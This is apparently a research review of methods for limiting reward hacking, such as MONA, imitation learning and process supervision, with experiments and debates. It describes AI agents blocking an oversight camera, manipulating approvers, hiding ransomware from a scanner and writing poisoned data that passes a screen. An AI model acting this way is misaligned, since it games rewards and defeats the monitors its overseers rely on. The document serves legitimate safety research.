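The language-model tasks had only two steps. For longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used a simple simulation called Camera Dropbox, a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. Its designers want it to push in only one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, which earns nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1.

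To calculate the overseer's approval, the researchers found the best behaviour under a corrected reward that penalises a second box. They then rated each action by how well an agent would do if it followed that behaviour afterwards.

They averaged ten runs of each method with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data they released:

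| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box, as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked only because it guided the agent towards the intended behaviour so early that the agent never discovered the hack. They began training from an agent that always hacked. MONA stopped the hacking and taught the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it had needed from scratch, with similar results in all three runs. This matters for language models, which may already know many hacks before this kind of training begins.

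A developer can also choose a horizon between a single step and the whole task. With a horizon of three steps, for example, the agent would maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + A₃

where A₃ is the overseer's approval at the step after those three. Farquhar and colleagues tried every horizon from one step up to the full 50, and added random errors to the approval to imitate a fallible overseer. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough to do the task. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors there was some horizon at which it performed well without hacking.

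The safe range depended on how difficult the hack was. When the researchers changed the boxes so that blocking the camera took two or three of them, the agent could have a longer horizon before it began to hack. In a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest harmful hack will take, so a developer would have to guess cautiously. A longer horizon also doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent gains 91 points if it looks one step ahead but loses 91 if it looks two steps ahead.

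The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. A natural step might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. If a month of work counted as one step, MONA would offer little protection.

### Why approval must not come from a strong predictor of outcomes

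The overseer's approval has to reflect whether a step looks like a good idea. A prediction of the later reward can't replace that judgment when the reward has a loophole. In the worked example, suppose the overseer could predict the later reward for the code perfectly and added it to the approval. Weak tests would then be worth 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 under MONA and thorough tests 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, exactly as under ordinary RL, so training would favor weak tests again.

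Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in the loan experiment, where the agent summarises an application and then decides based on that summary. They replaced the overseer's judgement of the summary with the result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later step, but it learned to write summaries that swayed the fixed copy, and the forbidden information affected the decisions again.

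There are many possible ways to produce approval. Farquhar and colleagues arrange six of them roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the step would help | Rules out steps that only a more capable agent could follow up |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Rules out steps whose value the overseer can't see |
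| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a market in which traders bet on the result | The forecast may be high because the traders foresee a successful hack |
| Actually finishes the task, in reality or in a simulation, and scores the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation and scores the result | Reinforces any hack that works in the simulation |
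| Lets the agent finish in reality and scores the result | Is the same as ordinary RL |

Their main experiments used the second method. They don't rule out the third, and suggest that an overseer could commission a whole research project to judge a step. But an overseer who relies on a forecaster has to be sure that the forecaster would mention a hack, not just predict that it will succeed.

Two of their proofs show how MONA's performance depends on the approval it is trained with. If approval equals the long-run value of each action under the best possible behaviour, MONA finds that behaviour. But "best" means best by the measured reward, so if that reward has a loophole, this approval will favour exploiting it. If approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do after each action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because at each step it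 may find an action that the expert would not have chosen but that leaves the expert in a stronger position. So MONA, unlike pure imitation, could in principle produce an agent more capable than any person.

### How MONA relates to RL from human feedback

RLHF on single chatbot replies is already much like MONA, since it combines a short horizon with overseer approval. MONA extends this to agents. The overseer judges an action in the middle of a task by how much it should help with the rest of the task. The developer can also add reward from the environment for the current step or the next few.

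Like RLHF, MONA is also vulnerable to flattery, which needs only one step. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) to reduce flattery by showing raters a simulation of what each reply would lead to. A rater who saw that flattering advice ended badly would mark it down. But approval would then depend on outcomes, which is how the hack returned in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep outcomes out of the approval and address flattery in other ways, such as with AI tools that help the overseer spot it. They are betting that single-step hacks are easier to detect than multi-step ones.

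### Approval learned from examples

In the gridworld, the approval was calculated using the right answer. A developer of real agents would not have that answer, and would probably have to train a model to give approval, because people could not judge every step by hand. The test-writing experiment is mildly encouraging because MONA worked there even though the overseer was a language model that ignored coverage.

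Heath, an independent researcher, tried learned approval in the gridworld. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it was part of the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with calculated approval.

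These numbers don't yet show whether learned approval is safe or useful. The best run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiment had about a million, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. With more training, it might have learned the task or learned to exploit mistakes in the classifiers. Heath also ran most configurations only once. The original researchers suspected that hacking would return gradually as approval came to depend more on outcomes, but Heath's experiment is too small to test that.

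### What MONA costs in capability

Like any method that relies on overseer approval, MONA can't teach plans whose steps the overseer would not recognise as good. It also usually produces lower measured reward than ordinary RL, because it doesn't maximise total reward. This need not mean worse results, since the agents with lower measured reward in the test-writing experiment wrote the better programs.

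MONA should lose the most performance where results are easy to measure accurately but good steps are hard to recognise. Go is a clear case, since nobody disputes who has won, but an overseer would probably have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. Searching for mathematical proofs that a computer can check is probably similar. Outcome-based rewards have few loopholes in such tasks, so MONA gives up unfamiliar strategies for little added safety.

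MONA has another disadvantage on tasks with very many steps. If an agent takes 500 actions, MONA needs 500 judgements, whereas ordinary RL may need only one test of the result. The disadvantage should be smaller for work such as planning a research project, where the result is slow to arrive and hard to score, but an expert can tell fairly well in advance whether a plan makes sense. We don't know how large it would be on real agent tasks, because the language-model experiments had only two steps.

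In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for current systems. They thought reward hacking was still easy enough to detect and correct, and developers should improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They imagined an agent trained to make money online that discovers ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developer penalises the agent. Under ordinary RL the agent might then learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA it would have no reason to, because the overseer would not see compressing the code as a better idea.

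Their advice to wait is weaker than it was in 2025, because METR has found multi-step hacking in a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR caught it, so monitoring had not yet failed.

### Would good approval bring the danger back?

Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 essay against myopic training by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who doubts that the safety benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Myopic training requires the overseer to work out beforehand why each step will help, whereas in ordinary RL the overseer only has to recognise a good outcome. Ngo thought that training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades.

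Ngo also argues that myopic training changes less than it seems to. For any system of approval, there is a reward that makes the same behaviour optimal under ordinary RL:

reward for an action = approval of the action − γ × (highest approval available at the next step)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, an action has an approval of 0.8, and the best action after it would have an approval of 0.5. The equivalent reward is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. An ordinary RL agent adds the discounted value of the next step, 0.45, for a total of 0.8, so it ranks actions the same way as an agent that maximizes approval. If long-term planning helps one of them score well, it also helps the other.

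Defenders of myopic training accept the mathematics but reply that the rewards developers write are not like this one. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of finishing the race. A person asked to approve each move would not have approved the circling. A small mistake in an ordinary reward can make a disastrous plan the highest-scoring one, whereas under myopic training the overseer would have to approve every step of that plan.

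Ngo argues that an overseer good enough to train a very capable agent could also be manipulated. For example, an agent might write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the book will continue. A detailed prediction would contain the propaganda, which might persuade the overseer. A prediction too vague to persuade anyone would probably also be too vague for complicated work, such as choosing the right nuts and bolts months before a rocket is assembled.

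The experiments partly support each side. The failure with the fixed copy of the model is close to what Ngo feared, since the agent learned to manipulate a process that worked out the consequences of its actions. But training with crude approval produced a better programmer than ordinary RL did. People can also often recognise a good plan that they could not have thought of, and AI assistants might extend this ability. The disagreement is about agents far more capable than their overseers, so experiments on simple Python problems can't settle it. Ngo would prefer to add some myopic supervision to training that is mostly ordinary RL, and the intermediate horizons in the gridworld are one way to do that.

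Carlsmith has a different worry, which applies even if nobody manipulates the overseer. An overseer who approves steps for their long-run usefulness trains the agent to pursue long-term goals, even though each episode is short. Carlsmith thinks this, like training on long episodes, makes a model more likely to start caring about what happens after the episode ends. Such a model might then behave well during training for strategic reasons.

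### Incentives that leak between episodes

Even if every update to the weights depends on a single step, another part of the training process may favour behaviour with later benefits. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), who ran the experiment in which Q-learning gave points away to the next day's agent, also studied population-based training in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. This method trains several learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Each learner may be myopic, but the selection favours those that have ended up performing best, including any that improved their own future conditions.

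In one of their tests, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess is always zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, it loses accuracy now but makes the other number easier to predict next time. Programs did not do this under ordinary training. When the researchers added population-based training, many programs learned to, although the measure of accuracy had not changed. In another test, a simulated news recommender could improve its score by changing its users as well as by predicting them better. Population-based training made the users' interests shift sooner, faster and further.

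MONA could have the same problem. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent with MONA and releases the one that completes the most long projects. That choice selects for long-term results, even though no single training update did. Choosing once among 20 versions applies far less pressure than millions of updates, but the pressure grows if the developer repeatedly trains a new generation from the winner and chooses again.

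Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it does not benefit from its earlier changes. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. A developer using MONA could instead choose between versions by the overseer's approval and measure long-term results only as a check. That rule would be hard to keep if the check showed that a rejected version did the job better.

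## Can a frontier model be trained mostly by imitation?

MONA shortens the horizon of RL, but the model still learns by trying things and being scored on them. A stricter proposal would draw nearly all of a model's abilities from pretraining and use RL only to make the model helpful and polite. Developers built the chat assistants of 2022 and 2023 in roughly this way, and supporters of the proposal want them to keep using it for frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

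### Pure language modelling

Two LessWrong posts by the same author set out the idea. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, published in 2023 a few months after ChatGPT, argues that people can monitor language models fairly easily because the models reason in readable text. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI with broad knowledge, whether above or below human level. The post also argues that learning to predict should put little pressure on a model to exceed human ability. For example, training a model to predict human chess moves doesn't reward it for playing better than people do. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned board games by reinforcement learning, which didn't limit it to the human level.

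The post also gives a reason to doubt that prediction produces agents with plans of their own. Two language models might give equally good answers, with one also able to word them so that a later copy of itself picks up a plan no human reader would notice. The training objective wouldn't favour that model, because it measures only how well each model predicts the next token. If a developer instead rewarded the final result of a long chain of steps, hidden messages might help, and training could reinforce them.

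Under this proposal, progress would come from using models better. A program can call a language model hundreds of times, let it search the web, and have it check its own drafts, with every intermediate step written in ordinary language. According to the post, systems built from models no stronger than GPT-4 might come close to human level this way.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* appeared in December 2024, after OpenAI announced o3. It accepts chains of thought, as well as RLHF and similar fine-tuning that doesn't make a model much more capable. It objects to what it calls open-ended RL, which aims to make a model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems. Such training rewards planning ahead and removes the natural stopping point at human level.

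By then the author admitted to having perhaps been too optimistic about how much commercial effort would go into chaining existing models. A later review of the 2023 post adds that language models did become agents, because people deliberately built software to make them agents. Seth, a commenter on the 2024 post, similarly argues that anyone can tell a capable model to keep pursuing a goal with certain tools, and that customers want a system that does their work. Avoiding open-ended RL therefore doesn't prevent people from building agents, though it does affect which habits those agents have learned.

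### A weaker model with RL, or a stronger one without?

One reply to the 2024 post reverses its argument. The commenter compares two equally capable AI systems. One has a modest base model (the model produced by pretraining) and has learned through RL to reason at length in writing. The other has a much stronger base model and no such RL. The commenter would prefer the first system because more of its reasoning is written out. The second can do more within a single forward pass (the internal calculation that produces one token), and nobody can read that calculation directly.

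The post's author answers that developers shouldn't treat the level of capability as fixed, because the priority is to keep it below a dangerous level. The author adds that a model can reason at length without any open-ended RL when prompted to. The commenter agrees, but thinks that without RL the base model would have to be stronger to get the same results. This dispute depends largely on how much extra pretraining it takes to make up for the missing RL, which can in principle be measured. Whether RL also makes the written reasoning less trustworthy is a separate dispute.

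### How safe is an imitator?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even very advanced imitators would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to tell from a real one, so training to imitate discourages that behaviour.

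Most of the counterarguments they discuss involve part of the imitator acquiring its own goal. For example, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person well may require deciding what to think about, so the imitator may contain a subsystem that makes those decisions in order to predict accurately. Such a subsystem might try to seize the world's computers to improve its predictions.

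Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting the next action is a short-term goal, and that the subsystem would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. Its choices have so far changed only the computation it belongs to, so the hypothesis that they affect nothing else explains all of its experience. An efficient learner prefers this simpler hypothesis to one in which the choices also affect the outside world, which requires an extra causal link that the subsystem has never observed. The reply is weaker if the model's own output returns in later training data, because its choices then have visible effects outside the computation.

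Their main argument is about extinction, but imitation can also do many lesser harms. The text that developers collect includes fraud, propaganda and stories about machines that turn on their makers, and a model that imitates a dishonest writer well will be dishonest. The argument from history also has a gap, because a company can run a million fast copies of an imitator. No person has ever had a million copies of themselves at work, so the fact that one human has never managed something is weaker evidence that all those copies couldn't do it together.

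Filtering the training data is only a partial safeguard. In October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stress test in which they told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Imitation also spreads good behaviour, as Anthropic found when it trained models on stories of well-behaved AI systems. In both cases the trained model's safety depends on the data.

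### Imitators with stronger guarantees

Conjecture, a London start-up, proposed "cognitive emulation" in 2023. It wanted AI systems that reason the way people do, through steps that people can follow, so that developers know beforehand what a system can and can't do. A language model trained on human text, by contrast, imitates only what people wrote, and the calculation behind its output may be nothing like human thought.

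In 2021, Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed a mathematical design for an imitator that asks its human demonstrator for help when it is unsure. The imitator keeps a collection of possible descriptions of the demonstrator, weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actions so far, and drops those with too little weight. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining description assigns to it.

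Suppose an email assistant has two descriptions left:

| Action | Description A | Description B | Probability the imitator uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Archive the message | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Delete the whole mailbox | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The lowest figures add up to 70%. The other 30% of the time, the assistant asks the demonstrator to take over. It never deletes the mailbox on its own, even though deletion is quite likely under description B.

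The guarantee follows from the rule. As long as the true description is still in the collection, the imitator can't choose any action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the demonstrator would take an action with probability p, and the imitator asks for help with probability q, the chance of that action is at most

p + q × p

which is never more than twice p. Over many steps these factors can multiply, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer as the imitator learns, and that events the demonstrator would have made very unlikely stay unlikely. The catch is that the collection must contain the true description. Nobody can do these calculations exactly for a frontier model, and the method also needs a demonstrator who is available and competent to answer.

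Uncertainty about the demonstrator causes trouble for a common compromise too. Developers often let RL improve a model but add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The model then maximises

reward − β × (distance from the base model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure of distance is called KL divergence. If a model always takes an action to which the base model gives probability q, the distance is log₂(1/q) bits.

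*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows that this penalty may fail to restrain an advanced agent when the base model predicts what a trusted person would do. Suppose the person would take some harmful action with a probability of one in a trillion. If the penalty were measured against the person's own probabilities, it would be about 40 bits for that action. But the predictor has never seen this situation, so its uncertainty is greater and it might assign the action a probability of one in a thousand, which reduces the penalty to about 10 bits. A plan that earns reward for a long time could easily outweigh that. The paper argues that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, though its experiment with an RL-trained language model suggests that the theory is relevant to real systems.

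### Imitation or approval?

People who think imitation is safe still disagree about whether to prefer it to RL on an overseer's approval. In 2023, Cohen argued about this with Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, in the comments under one of Christiano's posts. Much of the exchange is on Cohen's LessWrong page, *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*.

Cohen and Christiano both liked the idea of getting strong performance from chains of thought and from splitting hard tasks into parts that people understand. Cohen concluded that developers should rely on these methods and avoid long-horizon RL. Christiano expected that this would probably not be competitive, because the system would have to go through slow, laborious reasoning every time. He proposed using a form of distillation, training the model to produce directly what the long process would have produced.

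A developer could distill the long process by training a model to imitate its output. Christiano thought this much more likely to be competitive than no distillation, but expected the imitation objective to hurt performance significantly and create odd side effects. One plausible reason is that an imitator has to match everything about its examples, including unimportant turns of phrase. A model too small to reproduce the substance may use its capacity to copy the wording.

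The alternative is to train the model on approval from an overseer, who scores each proposal before anyone carries it out. The overseer may first read a justification or consult AI assistants. A model trained this way can concentrate on what the overseer values, and it can become better than the overseer at the task, since judging a proposal is often easier than writing a good one. Christiano thought this was about as safe as imitation, and guessed that it cut the risk of being hopelessly uncompetitive by perhaps 30%.

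Cohen accepted the safety claim only under a stricter definition of carrying out an action. If an overseer discusses a business plan with a large group of people and AI assistants before scoring it, the plan has already affected all of them, and the model might learn to influence that discussion. Cohen thought a short horizon within the discussion would be enough to prevent extinction, but wasn't sure how short it had to be. Ngo similarly worried that a model might manipulate an overseer who works out the consequences of its actions in detail.

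They also disagreed about which risk to take to improve performance. Christiano preferred training a smaller model on approval to training a larger one by imitation, because he was more afraid of what a very large network might learn internally. Cohen thought changing the objective was more likely to cause problems than enlarging an imitator, though he thought neither was very likely to cause them. Christiano said he would quickly change his mind if evidence showed that RL on approval made models of equal ability more likely to deceive their trainers than imitation did. Neither offered an experiment, but testing for that difference would do more to settle the disagreement than further argument.

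### How outcome selection returns as imitation

Christiano also objected that a rule against RL would still allow a developer to train a model on its own best attempts, which can produce the same reward hacking. In this method, known by names such as expert iteration and rejection sampling, the developer has the model make many attempts at each problem, discards the failures and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Every update is ordinary next-token prediction, so the training is mathematically a form of imitation.

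Its effect is that of RL. Let π(y) be the probability that the model makes attempt y, and let r(y) be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Fine-tuning on the successes pushes the weights, on average, in the direction

Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) × r(y)

Here ∇ is the change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The two sides are equal because π(y) × ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y). The sum on the right is the model's average reward. So the first update on a fresh batch of successes has exactly the same direction as an update in the simplest policy-gradient RL. Qin and Springenberg made this connection in the title of a 2025 paper, which describes supervised fine-tuning on curated data as reinforcement learning.

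Geodesic's toy example, in which honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and the hack always succeeds, shows what this can do. Suppose that in each round the developer keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to copy them perfectly:

| Rounds of copying successes | Honest attempts | Hacked attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 49% | 51% |
| 20 | 9% | 91% |

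Each round multiplies the ratio of hacked to honest attempts by 1/0.8, or 1.25. The model never receives a reward, yet after ten rounds it hacks about half the time. If the attempts are week-long projects, the method also copies the early moves that set up the later success, so it has the long horizon that MONA is meant to avoid.

Distillation can bring in outcome selection indirectly. A developer trains a teacher model by RL on results, has it solve many problems, and trains a student to copy the solutions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this in January 2025, when it fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its RL-trained model R1. The student is trained only by imitation, but if the teacher has learned to write programs that recognise the test inputs, the student will learn to do so too.

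Leading developers mix the stages of training in similar ways. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how developers reuse records of agents' earlier practice runs in several stages of training, including mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on selected material after the main pretraining. A model can therefore pick up habits formed by RL before its own RL begins. Text written by RL-trained models has also spread across the web, where developers collect it for the next round of pretraining.

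Some sources of examples don't have this problem. Human demonstrations keep the safety property of imitation if nobody has filtered them by result. Examples that an overseer picked for their good steps, without looking at the outcomes, more or less keep it too, but a collection of successes from an RL-trained agent does not.

### How much of training is now RL?

Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing power (compute) between training stages. The figures below come from developers' statements and from outside estimates by Kourabi and Patel. Some cover all post-training (everything after pretraining), not just RL.

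| Model | Compute compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Probably under 5%, all post-training | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| Qwen models (Alibaba), as of January 2026 | About 5%, all post-training | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10%, all post-training | DeepSeek's statement |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 100%, RL | xAI's launch chart, July 2025 |
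| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Over 100%, all post-training | Cursor's statement, February 2026 |

The last row is a special case, because Cursor makes a programming tool and started from an existing base model. Even without it, imitation's share of training compute varies widely. It was more than 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about half for Grok 4. All of these figures date from 2025 or early 2026, and Kourabi and Patel describe the leading developers as intent on scaling RL further. Google had already increased RL's share for Gemini 3, although they think it remained small compared with its rivals'.

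A small share of compute can have a large effect. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. On AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. If the two do share a base, the gap gives a rough idea of how much capability would be lost by stopping at GPT-4o. The gap doesn't measure the effect of RL alone, since o1 also writes far more working before it answers.

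At first, developers could improve models with little extra compute by scaling up RL, because they had hardly used it. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1. Ten times as much RL raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of 9%. Once RL also uses 100, ten times as much raises the total from 200 to 1,100. The performance gains don't grow to match. On OpenAI's published curve for o1, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%.

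RL also needs tasks, whereas pretraining could draw on the existing web. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell practice environments for agents. A working copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One automated method started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and produced 21,336 usable programming tasks. A developer who kept to imitation would avoid the costs of heavy RL use but would also give up its benefits.

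Pretraining also continues to improve models. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from scaling it up. A developer is therefore choosing between two methods that both work, and what it would lose by giving up RL depends on how much more pretraining the same money would buy.

### How little a pass or fail can teach

RL requires a lot of compute, partly for a mathematical reason that the philosopher Toby Ord worked out in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compared how much information each kind of training can give a model per token processed.

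In pretraining, a model learns a little from each token of text. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes between 16 and 17 bits. Because some tokens are much more common than others, this falls to about 11 bits for a model that has learned only their frequencies. A well-trained model can predict most of that information from the context, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

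As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity by the size of its training text. About 10¹² weights can hold roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits, and the text had about 10¹³ tokens. The result is about 3 bits of storage per token, which is consistent with his claim.

In RL with a pass or fail at the end, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns anything. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

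−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

This is at most 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it is 0.47 bits and at 99% only 0.08, because the result is rarely a surprise. The length of the task does the rest:

| Training | Information per token, at most | Compared with late pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | About 3 bits | – |
| RL, 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times less |
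| RL, 1 million tokens of agent work | 0.000001 bits | 3 million times less |

Ord took 10,000 tokens as typical of reasoning on hard maths problems at the time of o1, and guessed a million for agent tasks that take a person an hour or two. As developers train on longer tasks, models learn less information per token. An agent that worked for a month and then received one pass-or-fail verdict would learn at most one bit.

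Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and that a model may not learn everything it could from either kind of training. He also notes that a developer can give partial marks, which carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether a program works is nearly always worth knowing, whereas much of what pretraining teaches is as trivial as how somebody worded a hasty comment online. OpenAI's results with GPT-4o show that a few well-chosen bits can have a large effect.

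According to Ord, RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became far better than people at the games they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, so its gains tend to be broad. He expected that as RL took up a larger share of training, models would show fewer surprising new abilities outside the areas their developers train them on.

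This is partly good news for supporters of imitation. It suggests that pretraining will remain the main source of breadth. It also means that feedback on every step has an advantage in principle, since 500 judgements of an agent's actions can carry much more information than one judgement at the end. But RL is strongest where imitation has the most trouble, on tasks that go beyond what people have already shown how to do.

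### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

If RL only makes a model use abilities it already had, a developer could give up RL and still hope to reach those abilities another way. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL mostly does work like this. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k for k attempts. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts.

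An invented example shows how both can be true. A base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL it solves A in 90% of attempts and has stopped trying the approach that works for B. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives these averages over the two problems:

| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
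|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 93% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model much more useful but has also narrowed the range of its answers, an effect researchers call sharpening. Others disputed that sharpening is all RL does. Researchers at Nvidia reported later in 2025 that a model trained with RL for much longer, on more varied tasks, solved problems that the base model failed to solve however many attempts it had.

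*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the order of training explains part of the disagreement. The researchers pretrained a small, 1-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained each copy on maths problems in three ways: fine-tuning on worked solutions, RL on final answers, and fine-tuning followed by RL.

In the researchers' school maths example, RL after fine-tuning produced sharpening, raising the success rate with one attempt but slightly lowering the rate with 32 attempts. When they applied RL directly to the same pretrained model, both rates rose. The researchers think a model that has already studied the worked solutions has little left to discover on those questions, whereas one that hasn't can find new approaches through its own attempts.

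RL also worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised the share of school problems solved at the first attempt from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did better at the first attempt than fine-tuning alone, and about as well as the two combined, although the model saw no worked solutions during RL. Before then, the results depended heavily on chance. Some runs improved a lot and others hardly at all, and the researchers reported the best of four.

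On harder competition problems, RL alone raised scores by 5 to 10 points, but they stayed below those from fine-tuning on worked solutions. RL has little to reinforce when a model rarely gets a right answer. The successes on school maths also depended on imitation, since a fifth of the pretraining text was high-quality maths. The experiment shows that RL can extend what a small model can do, but only after the model has learned from imitation.

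*Position: RL Should Be Used to Adjust Foundation Models, NOT Abused*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is based on a similar reading of the evidence. It argues that developers should pretrain and fine-tune on examples first, then use RL to make good behaviour more reliable. The argument is mainly about cost and stability, but the paper also warns that a stronger optimiser will exploit a faulty reward more effectively. It recommends that before using RL, developers ask whether good examples are available, whether the model can already do the task sometimes, and whether anyone can diagnose its failures and check its successes.

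This only partly supports the pure language modelling proposal. The position paper doesn't claim that RL can never create new abilities, and it would allow RL on hard problems, which the 2024 post opposes. It also calls for comparisons of methods at equal compute. At frontier scale, these would show how much performance a developer gives up by sticking to imitation.

### Paying for the missing RL when the model is used

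If RL mostly sharpens the base model, a developer that avoids RL saves compute in training but needs more when the model is used. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts needs 114 attempts for a 90% chance of solving it at least once, while an RL-trained model might need one or two. The developer would pay for the extra attempts every time a customer asked a question.

Someone would also have to find the right answer among the 114 attempts. A program can do this for a mathematical proof in a formal language. For a business plan or a medical diagnosis, there is often no reliable check, so the extra attempts help much less. Selecting answers by testing them also brings back some of the original problem, because a bad answer that passes the test can be selected. But selection doesn't change the model's weights, so the model doesn't get better at producing such answers unless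 the developer later trains it on the selected ones.

If RL also adds abilities that the base model wouldn't show in any number of attempts, a developer relying on imitation would need a stronger base model or demonstrations from people who already have those abilities. Neither helps much with problems that nobody has solved, because there are no solutions to imitate and a checkable result may be the only guide.

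## Does rewarding good steps work as well as rewarding good results?

For many important tasks, nobody can check the result in time to train on it. In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun give examples such as forecasting the long-term effects of vaccines, designing government policy and doing research on AI alignment. Other tasks produce results quickly, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. Training on results would therefore improve AI much faster at these tasks than at long-range planning, where Stuhlmüller and Byun thought society needed more help.

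When results are hard to check, people often trust a process instead. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it. Archaeologists can't look up the age of the first stone tools, so they infer it from the age of the sediment around them. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to train AI in a similar way, by splitting a long task into short subtasks that a person can understand and giving demonstrations or feedback on each. For example, to find out whether iron supplements help someone, an AI system would search for studies, discard those that were not randomised trials or had studied very different people, and combine the rest.

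Their other argument is that a system can game a measure of results. Such a measure usually records whether things seem good, which can differ from whether they are good. A capable enough system will eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easiest way to raise the measure. Uesato and colleagues describe how an assistant trained on total user satisfaction might nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Overseer approval with a short horizon, as in MONA, would remove that incentive, but most experiments on process supervision test step-level reward, which doesn't automatically remove it.

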